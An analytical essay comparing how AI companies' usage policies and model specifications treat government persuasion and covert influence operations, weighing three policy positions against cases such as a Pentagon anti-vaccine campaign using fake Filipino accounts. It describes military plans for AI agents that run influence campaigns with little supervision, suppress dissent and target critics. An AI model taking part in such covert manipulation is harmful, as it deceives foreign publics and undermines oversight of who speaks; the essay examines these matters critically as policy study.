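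OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about open campaigning. It prohibits political campaigning, lobbying, and foreign or domestic election interference. Its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Users may have ChatGPT draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not campaign posts or personalised messages for distribution, even if a human reviews each one first. The ban applies to all users, so it covers a foreign ministry that openly backs a party abroad. An embassy's campaign for a trade deal probably isn't "campaigning", since it mentions no candidate, but it could well count as lobbying, which the page doesn't define.

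The two companies therefore disagree about signed, truthful persuasion that a machine adapts to each reader. Anthropic has removed its specific ban, while OpenAI has kept one for campaigns. Position one, as usually stated, doesn't settle whether to allow such persuasion, because nothing about the message is hidden except perhaps why a particular reader received it.

OpenAI's rules also depend on who the client is. Users need its review and approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose, so a military psychological operations unit that wanted to translate an honest evacuation leaflet would have to get permission first.

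The other companies' policies are less clear about what a ministry may do. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans scams and other deceptive actions. Where the aim is to deceive, it also bans undisclosed impersonation, misleading claims about government or democratic processes, and passing off AI output as solely human work. It allows exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm. Any government would claim such benefits for its own covert campaign, but Google would decide whether the exception applied.

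SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers Grok, the assistant from the company formerly called xAI. It forbids fake accounts, deceptive impersonation of real people, and the fabrication of identities, credentials and endorsements. These bans would apply to Godsin and his doctorate, but the embassy's secretly paid professor is hard to fit under any of them.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits disinformation, impersonation, fake engagement and passing off the model's output as human. Llama 4 is an open-weight model, so Meta can't monitor how people use it. Customers who use Meta's newer models through its online service agree to a separate policy. According to ConductAtlas, the service's August 2026 terms make customers responsible for labelling AI-generated content where the law requires it, so the duty varies from country to country.

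| Company | What it bans | Does it name states? | Is open state propaganda allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fake people and outlets, hidden sponsors, disguised networks, seeded sources, tools for these, misleading information | Not in its rules on deception | Yes, by implication, if accurate |
| OpenAI | Deceit, impersonation, campaigning, lobbying, election interference | "Foreign or domestic" interference; security and intelligence uses need approval | Partly; not mass campaign messages or lobbying |
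| Google | Deceptive actions, impersonation, misleading claims about government | No | No rule against it |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Disinformation, impersonation, fake engagement | Not in its rules on deception | No rule against it |
| SpaceXSI | Fake accounts, impersonation, fabricated identities and endorsements | Not in its rules on deception | No rule against it |

All five companies ban some form of impersonation, but only Anthropic explicitly bans hidden sponsorship. This is a large gap if position one is to work across the industry, because a state with money can hire real people and has little need for fake ones.

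### What the companies tell the models

Usage policies bind customers. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these matter because the model receives a request before any investigator sees it.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a revision of the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty here means the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of. This does little to protect the audience of a covert campaign, because a model that writes a comment in the voice of a made-up student hasn't lied to its user, who knows the student doesn't exist.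 Any protection for readers has to come from the other values, particularly the instructions to account for foreseeable consequences and to consider the people affected.

OpenAI has addressed manipulation more directly. In the early 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, it told models not to "facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views", as Mowshowitz recorded in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This was a platform-level rule, which took precedence over developer and user requests. By October 2025, the *Model Spec* (2025) included red lines, one of which forbids using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged in the latest revision. They apply equally to allied and hostile governments, though "manipulation" leaves much for the model to interpret.

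Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more weight on character. The January 2026 version distinguishes Claude's own honesty from the writing it does for others. Persuasive writing at a user's request doesn't count as lying, so Claude can draft a one-sided speech for a minister. Claude should not itself influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason.

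The constitution also tells Claude not to help anyone gain or keep power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether those involved use a fair process or rely on fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. Process and openness concern conduct, which fits position one, but accountability concerns who the client is. Anthropic's constitution and usage policy therefore don't quite express the same position. If an unelected ruler wanted a signed and accurate series of articles praising his government, the usage policy would seem to allow it, while the constitution gives Claude a reason to hesitate.

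### Why judge the conduct?

Supporters argue that a provider can recognise deception more reliably than it can recognise a legitimate government. A request for seven journalist personas with invented careers is evidence of deceit whoever sends it. OpenAI could describe the deception in all nine of its 2026 cases, but in most of them it would have had little basis for judging the client's legitimacy. Even when the client is known, the provider would have to decide whether legitimate governments include elected ones that jail journalists, or juntas that hold their country's seat at the United Nations. An AI company has no special competence to make these decisions and would face pressure from its home government over each one.

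This argument is strong for fake people but much weaker for concealed sponsorship, which rarely shows in the text itself. To prove concealed sponsorship, the provider still has to identify the client, though it can avoid the harder task of deciding whether that client is legitimate. Rijo notes that Anthropic can now act when it suspects a violation, whereas its 2025 policy referred to learning of one. This change should make it easier to enforce the rules against covert campaigns, which providers can rarely prove in full, but it also increases the risk of closing an honest customer's account.

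A separate argument for this position rests on equal treatment. A company that sells to customers around the world can defend one rule for everybody more easily than a list of governments allowed to run covert campaigns. An ally that loses its account can't say that the provider excuses the same conduct in others, and a rival has a weaker case that the provider serves American policy. Equal treatment also protects people in friendly countries, who have as much interest as anyone else in knowing who is addressing them.

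The present rules treat governments less equally than they appear to. Because the companies block some regions, an official in Tehran can't get Claude's help even with an honest press release, while states in the regions they serve can get help with open advocacy. Providers may have good legal and security reasons for this, but the prohibitions are the only part of position one that they have adopted for every state, and a government contract can set even those aside.

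Social media companies offer a precedent. In a filing with California's attorney general, Meta lists its standard on inauthentic behaviour among the rules that may address foreign political interference. Meta has acted against very different operators for this kind of deception. It banned the Israeli firm Stoic, and in 2023 it linked Chinese law enforcement to Spamouflage, a pro-China network that it called the largest covert operation it had ever disrupted, according to KQED. Anthropic's policy forbids using Claude to get around other platforms' terms, so a customer who uses Claude to run fake Facebook accounts breaks both companies' rules.

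The comparison is limited because Meta can see accounts on its own site acting together, while an AI company often sees a draft that could have an innocent use. A novelist may want a fake news bulletin, and a security researcher may want examples to train a detector. Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction from its ban on impersonation and fake personas, which covers the novelist. The precedent also supports only part of the position, because a platform can remove a fake account without deciding whether its posts are true, but an assistant that refuses false claims has to decide what is false.

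### Open outlets that mislead

Critics of position one say it puts too much trust in labels. A state broadcaster can put its name on every page and still lie, and a large broadcaster reaches far more people than most fake accounts in the takedown reports.

Supporters can reply that position one forbids false claims as well as false identities. Anthropic's ban on misleading information applies to both signed and anonymous articles. If the former Sputnik Moldova editor's articles ran under a state outlet's own name, for instance, a supporter of position one would have to object to their content, because their source would not be disguised.

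That works for plain falsehoods that the model can recognise, but badly for selective reporting. A broadcaster can report every crime by migrants accurately and never mention that crime is falling, or cover a rival's scandals and ignore its own government's. "Misleading" could be defined broadly enough to include this, but it would then also include much ordinary government communication, and the assistant would have to judge what a fair account of each subject looks like. Most supporters would do better to concede that their rule lets states give a slanted account and relies on readers who know the source to make allowances for it.

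Those readers do need to see the source, and AI systems make it less certain that they will. Anthropic's clause on seeding applies only to content that misrepresents its origin, authorship or independence, so a state agency that openly publishes thousands of slanted articles doesn't violate it. If a chatbot later draws on those articles without naming their source, readers get unlabeled state propaganda. A ban on deceptive customers can't fix this, so the companies that build the chatbots would have to show the source in their answers.

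### People who need to hide

The other serious objection is that openness is dangerous for some people. A dissident may go to prison for a signed article, and a civilian in an occupied town may face worse. A government can easily use a rule requiring true identities against them.

Supporters insist that assistants judge conduct and ignore who the client is, so they can't exempt a dissident from the rule just because she isn't a state. They need to show that her conduct differs from that of a covert campaign.

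An anonymous writer usually withholds her name but expresses her own view, through one account, with no hidden sponsor and no pretence that hundreds of others agree. An assistant can help her write an unsigned leaflet without deceiving anyone about where the opinion comes from. Anthropic also bans using Claude to unmask or locate anonymous people in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them, as the Chinese operators did when they published dissidents' personal details.

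The purpose of the rules helps her more than their wording does. Anthropic bans fake personas that "mislead audiences about [the content's] origin" and exempts disclosed parody, satire and fiction, but not pseudonyms. An engineer who writes as "a teacher from the old town" so that the occupying forces can't trace her has created a false persona in the ordinary sense. A sensible reviewer would allow this, but a cautious model might not, so the rules would clearly be better with an explicit exception for individuals who disguise themselves for their own safety.

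The case becomes much harder when a foreign government pays her. Suppose a group of exiles runs a news site with a foreign ministry's money, and admitting it would endanger their relatives at home. On a plain reading, the group breaks the rule on concealed sponsorship if it uses Claude to write for the site. Refusing to help may silence accurate reporting that people in the country can't get elsewhere. Yet Radio Free Europe had roughly this arrangement, and any intelligence service running a front group could tell the same story about endangered exiles. An assistant can't check whether the story is true. Letting groups hide their sponsors would therefore allow the campaigns the rule is meant to stop, but letting writers hide their names would not. The exiles could keep their names secret and still tell readers that a foreign government funds the site, though in some countries even that would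 put them at risk.

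## Position two: help lawful governments, including with covert influence abroad

Under position two, the exiles could keep their sponsor secret as long as the ministry paying them belongs to a lawful government. Supporters think an assistant's response should depend on whose operation it is. They believe an elected government that acts under law may hide its role in a message abroad when it has good reason to, and that an AI company should help write that message. They think the same request from Moscow or Beijing should be refused.

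Most people who argue for this position are American officers, defence researchers and contractors. They write about what the military should build or buy, and rarely about what Claude or ChatGPT should refuse. But the military would need AI models to do what they propose, so their arguments also matter for the companies that provide them.

### The case for helping

Supporters usually start with what rival states are doing. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, argues in The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* that China and Russia already run AI campaigns at scale and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses". Wasickanin (2026), an Army major, writes in *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* that adversaries are outmanoeuvring the United States. A contributor to Small Wars Journal blames the approval process, and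 describes a case in which a request to answer a hostile rumour waits for a legal review designed for military strikes and is approved only after riots have started.

The takedown reports give this argument only modest support. The posts from China's "cyber special operations" drew little response, so an American copy might achieve as little. A government can also answer a rumour under its own name. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that offensive and defensive uses of these systems are two sides of the same coin, and that calling them a defence would let the United States use them exactly as its adversaries do.

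Supporters also point out that an elected government answers to voters, courts and a legislature, which is a reason to trust it more than the Chinese police. However, the people a covert campaign targets can't vote that government out, and the voters who could don't know about the campaign. The argument also covers more governments than its American supporters tend to have in mind. If an election and a lawful order are enough, the Philippines, which also elects its president, may use fake American accounts as freely as the United States may use fake Filipino ones.

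The most appealing argument is that words can replace force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff quote the historian Philip Taylor, who asked whether persuading a man to put down his weapon is really worse than shooting him. According to their doctrine, messages can reduce casualties on all sides by telling fighters how to surrender and civilians which areas to avoid. In their example from Peru, a small American team helped the authorities advertise rewards for information about the Shining Path, a violent insurgent group. Several informants who collected rewards said the posters and radio messages had prompted them to call the police.

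This is the military's own account of its success, but it's plausible. It is also a better argument for influence in general than for covert influence. Peruvian police and soldiers handed out the posters, and a caller who wanted the reward had to believe that the state would pay it. A soldier who reads a surrender leaflet also has to know whose promise he is relying on.

Finally, supporters object to a private company overruling a lawful order. Voters can remove a president but not an AI company's policy team. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and weapons raised a similar question. The objection is strong if a company quietly weakens a service it has agreed to provide, but much weaker if it declines the work beforehand, because declining doesn't overrule anyone. The military can still use its own staff, another supplier or an open-weight model.

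### What American doctrine permits

How much trust lawful authority deserves depends partly on how it approves and restricts operations. Under the Joint Chiefs' 2014 doctrine, a regional commander proposes a programme. The Secretary of Defense approves programmes that form part of a commander's regional or war plan, and the under secretary for policy approves those submitted separately. A programme may not begin until a separate execute order arrives. That order also specifies who may approve individual messages, and the doctrine favours delegating this to the lowest practical level so that approval is quick. In peacetime, the American ambassador to a country may restrict operations there.

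The audience has to be foreign, but the doctrine lists friendly and neutral populations among the possible targets. Psychological operations troops may work inside the United States after a natural disaster, but only to deliver a civilian agency's public information, a task the military doesn't count as a psychological operation.

Planners state in each programme's attribution plan whether the source is the United States or a partner, whether the government will acknowledge its role immediately or later, and whether "non-attribution" is authorised. An unsigned leaflet can therefore be within the rules if a senior official has approved it.

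Federal law requires a presidential finding for covert action, meaning operations in which the government intends to hide its role, but exempts "traditional military activities". The Joint Chiefs note that their main instruction on military information support operations (MISO) "does not authorize covert MISO". The public text makes it hard to tell non-attributed operations from covert ones. The Department of Defense's later instruction, *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)* (2016), may say more, but it is a controlled document that the public can't read.

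This secrecy makes position two hard to put into practice. A provider that wanted to help only with properly approved operations would need to see the approval, but clandestine programmes are among the government's most closely held secrets. The assistant itself can check even less, and cannot tell a user who truthfully says that the under secretary has approved a set of fake accounts from one who is lying. Position two can therefore work only for customers whose identity the provider has verified, in practice through a contract.

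### What Special Operations Command wants

In August 2025, The Intercept disclosed a list of technology that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The command wanted teams of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision), each with a specialised role, "to increase the scale of influence operations". It complained that the internet moves too fast for soldiers to influence an online audience by themselves.

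The software would collect posts, analyse the situation and answer with suitable messages. It should be able to reply to people, "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material to cite in friendly arguments. Anthropic's rule against seeding sources would forbid that material if it hid its origin.

The command also wanted the system to "access profiles, networks, and systems" of anyone trying to discredit its messages, and to use what it found to target that person more precisely. This needn't involve hacking. Journalists and researchers who expose an operation would be obvious targets. Planners would test campaigns on simulated people before release, and eventually on "comprehensive models of entire societies".

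Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, replied that its online operations comply with American law, do not target the American public and keep humans responsible for decisions. Officers could perhaps extend the delegation they already practise by approving the themes and letting the agents write the replies. But if officers had to approve each reply, the system would lose the speed the command wants from it.

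Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, distinguished deceiving foreign soldiers about a raid from using a system that argues with civilians and suppresses their objections. He would not worry much if the soldiers expected a raid by helicopter on Wednesday morning when it was coming by boat on Tuesday night.

Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Atlantic Council, doubted that the software would work. He warned that officers who know little about a country may rely on a model that produces the answers they want. Models have improved a lot since he spoke, though American officials still described the agent-run campaigns of September 2026 as crude.

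It isn't clear whether the command has bought anything like this. In October 2026 it made a deal with Smack Technologies for an AI prototype to support joint military campaigning, according to DefenseScoop's *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026). "Campaigning" covers far more than messaging, so the prototype may have nothing to do with influence.

### The case for AI agents, with limits

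Yayboke makes a more careful case in a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He agrees with other commentators that the content of a message matters, but thinks the message also has to reach the right people at the right moment, which is difficult when China, Russia and Iran wall off much of their internet.

He would give this work to a team of AI agents. Some would search for the sites and accounts that matter in the target country, and human staff would check the list. Others would collect and filter posts from those sources, summarise them for commanders, flag sudden shifts in opinion, and suggest when and where to release a message. Agents could also write the message, but most of what he describes is research, nearly all of which an embassy's press office could use openly.

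Besides ruling out use at home, Yayboke says the agents' output should never encourage, condone or excuse harm to civilians. He suggests that agents could simulate thousands of outcomes to spot such risks in advance, and he wants people to control the process at several points. But he does not require the messages to be true or signed, and he writes that the United States "does not have to play fair" against foreign targets who won't restrain themselves.

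The ban on domestic use is the clearest of these limits and the hardest to guarantee. A provider could refuse to target American accounts, but it couldn't keep the text out of the United States. An English-language post written for readers in the Philippines can reach Americans within minutes, and an American newspaper may quote it.

The Joint Special Operations University's November 2025 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition*, is more ambitious. It calls for "cognitive superiority" over Russia and China, with Ukraine and the Indo-Pacific as its main examples of contested regions. Its proposal for "deepfake counter-messaging" could mean exposing an enemy's deepfakes or making some in return, and a provider would need to know which. In August 2026, the special operations leader Frank Bradley warned that AI fakes are destroying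 leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026), and American deepfakes would presumably reduce it further.

Other democracies have made less of a public case for this position. Small Wars Journal (2026) presents Ukraine as a model and credits government messaging, volunteer cyber groups and coordinated campaigns with countering Russian narratives. But much of the benefit it describes is resilience among Ukrainians themselves, whom Yayboke's rule would bar their government from targeting. Taiwan is discussed mainly as a target of influence operations, including those of GoLaxy, a Chinese company that reportedly uses AI to shape opinion there. Israel's government denied commissioning the Stoic campaign, so it had no reason to defend the campaign publicly.

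### The vaccine campaign

Position two relies on lawful authority to prevent abuse. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, contractors and researchers to show how that authority worked in one case.

In early 2020 China was promising poor countries masks and vaccines while its officials suggested, without evidence, that an American soldier had brought Covid-19 to Wuhan. General Jonathan Braga, who commanded US special operations in the Pacific, pressed Washington to fight back. At least six senior State Department officials objected that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear, and one recalled thinking that the US was "stooping lower than the Chinese".

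The Pentagon could ignore them because a secret order that Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed in 2019 treated competition with China and Russia like active combat and let commanders bypass the State Department. Congress also explicitly authorised clandestine military influence operations outside war zones that year. Reuters did not identify any official who approved the vaccine messages themselves.

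Soldiers and contractors in Tampa, Florida, then posed as Filipinos online. Reuters found at least 300 matching accounts on X, most of them created in the summer of 2020. One post said China's masks, protective equipment and vaccine were fake but the virus was real. Another told readers not to trust a vaccine from the country the virus came from. US Central Command ran its own version for Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East, claiming the Chinese vaccine contained pork gelatin. Sinovac, the manufacturer, said the vaccine contained no pork products.

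When the campaign began, the Chinese vaccines were still untested and some scepticism was reasonable. But the campaign continued after the Philippines began using Sinovac in March 2021, when Filipinos had few alternatives. The World Health Organization later approved the vaccine, although it was less effective than Pfizer's or Moderna's. A senior officer involved admitted that the team had not considered public health and was looking for ways to "drag China through the mud".

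Nobody knows how much harm the campaign did. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total, but Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, but a controversy over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos wary of vaccines. After the Reuters report, the Philippine health department asked for an investigation, according to The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign* (2024).

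Facebook did more than the military's own chain of command to stop the campaign. In the summer of 2020, it warned the Pentagon that it had easily identified the fake accounts. The Pentagon replied that many of them were used for counterterrorism and promised to end the Covid posts, and Facebook left some of the accounts up. When the posts continued, Facebook went to President Biden's new National Security Council, which in spring 2021 ordered the military to stop. Some deceptive posts still appeared that summer.

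The campaign is an awkward case for position two because it met most of the position's conditions. The government was elected, a cabinet secretary had signed the order, Congress had authorised this kind of work and the audience was foreign. A provider that deferred to lawful authority would have helped with the campaign. Yayboke's rule against condoning civilian harm would probably have excluded the posts, but only if someone had checked their content against it rather than trusting the people who approved them.

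### The accounts exposed in 2022

The second case overlaps with the first. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, analysed networks of pro-Western accounts that Twitter and Meta removed in July and August 2022. The Twitter data covered 146 accounts and almost 300,000 tweets, though some of those accounts belonged to an openly American programme. The covert accounts used sham news outlets and invented people with AI-generated faces. They praised American aid, condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and criticised China's treatment of the Uighurs.

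Much of this was probably true, but some of it wasn't. Co-author Renée DiResta later recalled one rumour that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing.

The average tweet got 0.49 likes, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, though two videos got hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook. The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data openly stated their connection to the US military. This comparison is hardly a fair experiment, but it doesn't support the idea that hiding the source attracts an audience.

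Nobody has publicly shown who approved these campaigns. Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as the presumptive countries of origin, while Meta named only the United States. The researchers did not attribute the covert accounts to any organisation. Reuters later saw an internal document from X (formerly Twitter) that linked more than 150 fake accounts to Central Command and its contractors in Tampa.

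### Better control or less covert work?

Defenders reply that these failures call for tighter control. Air forces sometimes bomb the wrong building, but few people conclude that countries should not have them. In the vaccine case, the diplomats' objections would have been enough to stop the campaign if Esper had not removed their veto.

The Pentagon tightened its rules after an internal review, begun in late 2021, uncovered the vaccine campaign and other messages that a senior official called "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military purpose. The review intensified after the Stanford researchers flagged some of the same accounts. The Pentagon then withdrew parts of Esper's order, required commanders to work closely with American diplomats, and restricted operations aimed at "broad population messaging".

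*Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) provides some outside evidence of a change. DiResta traced seven news sites to what appears to be a newer Pentagon network. The sites buy advertising and don't seem to rely on fake accounts to spread their articles. Posts from their main accounts on X had more than 67 million views. DiResta checked 42 articles from the Latin American site and found one major factual error. The sites disclose American government funding, but vaguely and without mentioning the military, whereas earlier sites had named Central Command. She could not verify 31 of the 55 bylines, and at least one outlet used an AI-generated newscaster. Among the users who challenged the posts, she found only one who correctly identified the American government as the funder.

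So the newer sites mislead readers less about facts than about who sponsors them. They also weaken the case for using fake personas, since the military seems to have bought a far larger audience than its fake Central Asian personas attracted.

Other evidence suggests that the Pentagon was still willing to use deception after the review. Its auditors found that military leaders had too little control over their contractors, but also faulted the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for "sloppy tradecraft", meaning it had hidden the accounts badly. The company won a new $493 million contract in February 2024 to continue clandestine influence work. In a 2023 strategy document, senior generals wrote that the military could weaken rivals with "disinformation spread across social media, false narratives disguised as news" and similar methods. The 2025 wish list, which includes simulated societies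 and automated replies, fits poorly with a restriction on messaging to broad populations.

Better control also requires some way to judge whether an operation is worth its risks. The Atlantic Council (2026) argues that clear messages will play a decisive part in deterring war, but complains that Western governments still measure what they did rather than whether it worked. Small Wars Journal discusses Cole Livieratos's argument that military "cognitive warfare" will fail, partly because its effects are hard to measure. If commanders can't show what a campaign achieves, they have little evidence to weigh against an ambassador's warning about its risks.

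The defenders' reply is strongest for narrow military work, such as deceiving enemy troops about a raid. For covert campaigns aimed at civilians, a provider that accepts position two could at least hold its government customers to the Pentagon's own later restriction. An assistant can often tell that a post about vaccines is meant for the general public, even though it can't see an execute order.

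## Position three: keep assistants out of state persuasion

Under position three, an assistant would refuse to write posts about Chinese vaccines for the Pentagon's fake Filipino accounts. It would also refuse to help the Philippine health department urge people, under its own name, to take the vaccine. A ministry could still have Claude summarise a budget or debug a website, but not write speeches, posts or adverts meant to persuade people.

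It is hard to name anyone who defends this position in full, so the case for it has to be pieced together from the arguments of people who might not endorse it. Scholars of persuasion and democracy supply most of the premises, but they tend to ask for milder measures, such as safeguards on accuracy or limits on election campaigns. AI providers have come closest in practice. Anthropic for a time banned nearly all political advocacy, and OpenAI still bans much of it.

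### Why refuse a government that signs its name?

Position one relies on readers to notice that a message comes from a ministry and judge it accordingly. Supporters of abstention can reply that a label addresses deception but not the imbalance of power. A citizen who disagrees with a government has to argue in their spare time, without its press office, public money or press attention. If persuasive writing costs almost nothing to produce, the side with more channels for distributing it gains more.

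Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems changed people's views in text conversations more than elite debaters did, which gives this worry some support. They suggest that whoever can most easily deploy the best systems could gain power, including nation states, which could use AI to replace the professional persuaders they now employ. Replacing them would also remove some people who might object, leak or resign.

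*Polarization by Design* (2025), a theoretical paper, models an elite that needs majority support to get its policies through. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, public preferences change from a fixed constraint on the elite into "something closer to a choice variable". When the elite in the model influences opinion, society tends to become more polarised, and cheaper persuasion speeds this up. This can happen even if the elite acts openly, so disclosure helps only if it makes people harder to persuade. The paper doesn't show that any government has done this, but its model illustrates the fear that elections are a poor check on a government that can cheaply change what voters want.

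Much depends on how well disclosure protects people, and the evidence is thin. Esposito and colleagues (2024) expected labels on AI interfaces to do little against manipulation, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. But those labels disclosed only that a machine had written the text, and people may care much more that a government paid for it. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* points out that people already discount what they hear from politicians and media they distrust. If so, an unpopular ministry's signature on a message protects readers, but a trusted ministry's signature might make the message more persuasive.

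The argument about foreign audiences also applies to signed messages. Suppose an embassy used an assistant to hold a separate, friendly conversation with each of a million voters in a neighboring country before a referendum. The voters would all know who was talking to them, but none could vote the embassy's government out. The argument is weaker than it seems, though, because the voters' own government can answer the embassy or expel its diplomats, and people in closed countries often want to hear from foreign governments, as Voice of America's listeners did.

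Supporters can also point to the power of AI companies. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if every side had equal access to persuasive AI, its makers could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If dozens of ministries drafted with the same two or three assistants, one company's training choices could influence official statements in all of them. The market is probably large, too. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post, guesses that propaganda is worth tens of billions of dollars a year, and argues that persuasion suits machine learning because the tasks are short and feedback is plentiful. Abstaining would keep a provider out of that market, but it wouldn't make the provider neutral, because refusing every government favours those that already have plenty of writers.

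### Anthropic's near-blanket ban

An assistant usually can't tell which users work for a state, but Anthropic's early policies avoided that problem by restricting political advocacy for private users too.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* of September 2023 barred businesses from using its products for political advocacy, lobbying and targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums. The company's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) attributed the ban to caution about a relatively new technology. For example, the company did not want candidates to build chatbots that pretended to be them.

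In June 2024 a more detailed ban from Anthropic took effect for all users. It prohibited using Claude to advocate for "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position" or to lobby officials, legislators or regulators. Lobbying included campaigns to sway the public on specific laws or policies. On a plain reading, the ban covered both a minister's signed article supporting a pension reform and a pensioner's letter to her representative opposing it.

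The ban was narrower than position three because it covered politics rather than all persuasion, so a health ministry could presumably still get help with a poster about washing hands. The policy also allowed exceptions for governments by contract. The ministry the pensioner was writing to might have negotiated one, an option she didn't have. Supporters of abstention would want stricter limits on governments than on citizens.

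### Why Anthropic loosened it

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced the first big change, which took effect on 15 September 2025. Users had complained that the blanket ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, so Anthropic narrowed it to uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes, or targeted voters. Anthropic still described AI's influence on democratic processes as a prominent risk.

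The November 2026 policy then dropped the ban on personalised targeting. In its October announcement, Anthropic called the change to the elections section "refocusing" and said it had refined its limits on political content in every version. Six days later, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gave the current aim as making Claude useful for political conversations while preventing election-related abuse.

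Figures in that post help explain the change. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only about 0.002% of conversations broke its election rules. That is nearly 3,000 political conversations for every violation. The 2024 ban would not have affected most of them, since people usually ask questions rather than request advocacy, but it would still have turned away many ordinary users to stop a few bad ones.

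The figures may understate the risk of the looser policy. They count conversations, not what people do with the results, and one prompt can produce a batch of posts. A ministry that wanted to automate its messages would also be more likely to use Anthropic's developer service than the consumer app.

The original reason for caution has arguably become stronger. To test AI against professional fundraisers, Hackenburg and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had consistently been the most persuasive model in their earlier experiments.

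OpenAI has kept its ban on mass campaign messages and says the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". This reasoning, which is close to Anthropic's in 2024, treats abstention as temporary but includes no way to tell when society has adapted. OpenAI's definition of campaigning might also let a sitting government promote its pension reform between elections, unless that counted as lobbying.

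### What abstaining would cost

The most obvious drawback of this position is its effect on public health. A health department that faced a campaign like the Pentagon's today could benefit from an assistant's help. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* describes emerging evidence that conversational AI can counter misinformation and weaken conspiracy beliefs, sometimes with lasting effects. Supporters of the position might let assistants inform people but not persuade them. That would allow "The vaccine is approved" but perhaps not "Get yours on Saturday", and a vaccination campaign needs both.

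Evacuation notices are also a problem for this position, because they are meant to persuade people to leave. An assistant could translate one into a dozen languages within minutes, and a provider that refused would be putting lives at risk to keep its rule simple. An exemption for immediate danger to life would deal with most cases. It would be harder to apply if the army issuing the notice was about to shell the town, since emptying the town might be part of its plan.

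Small states would lose more than large ones. An island's foreign ministry might have two press officers and nobody who writes good French or Mandarin. China and the United States can already pay for all the writers they need. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about small charities and grassroots activists, who could use cheap persuasion to compete with richer rivals.

Supporters can reply that large states would use the same tools and have more ways to reach people. The "Fish Food" tweets fit this, since follower counts seemed to matter more than the use of AI. But if large states' advantage comes mostly from their audiences, refusing to write for them won't reduce it much.

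Governments also need to rebut lies. After the "Dark Clark" hoax, Lima's education authority might well have wanted to put out a quick denial in Spanish and Polish. Under full abstention, an assistant couldn't help write it, because a denial is meant to change what people believe. The forgers could still carry on with an open-weight model. This is the clearest case against full abstention, since the refusal would protect only the people behind the hoax.

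### A narrower ban

A weaker version of position three would stop assistants from tailoring a government's messages to individuals and from helping it persuade its own citizens. It would allow most other open communication.

The case for a ban on personal targeting is fairly strong. Journalists and opponents can check a speech that everyone hears, but they can't check a million private messages, even if the ministry signs each one. A government could promise farmers something it denies to city voters. In an article carried by Brewminate, a political scientist and a legal scholar imagine "Clogger", a campaign system that would study hundreds of millions of voters individually and try to change how they vote. They are writing about elections, but a ruling party could do something similar with a ministry's data and budget.

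Anthropic's old clause would be a poor model for this ban because it covered only targeting based on people's profiles or data. A chatbot can adapt to someone during a conversation without any prior information about them. Hackenburg and colleagues also attribute much of AI's persuasive advantage to the amount of information it delivers, and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Anthropic now bans automated mass messages to voters only if the sender hides that a machine produced them, so a ministry that disclosed this could presumably send them.

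OpenAI's campaign rules are a better starting point. They forbid public-facing campaign chatbots and automated outreach, but let a person get help with a speech she will deliver herself. If OpenAI applied the same rules to ministries, state persuasion would stay closer to the speed at which people can do it themselves. The rules would need exceptions for messages that people need, such as a flood warning to everyone in a valley or a reminder to parents whose child has missed a vaccination.

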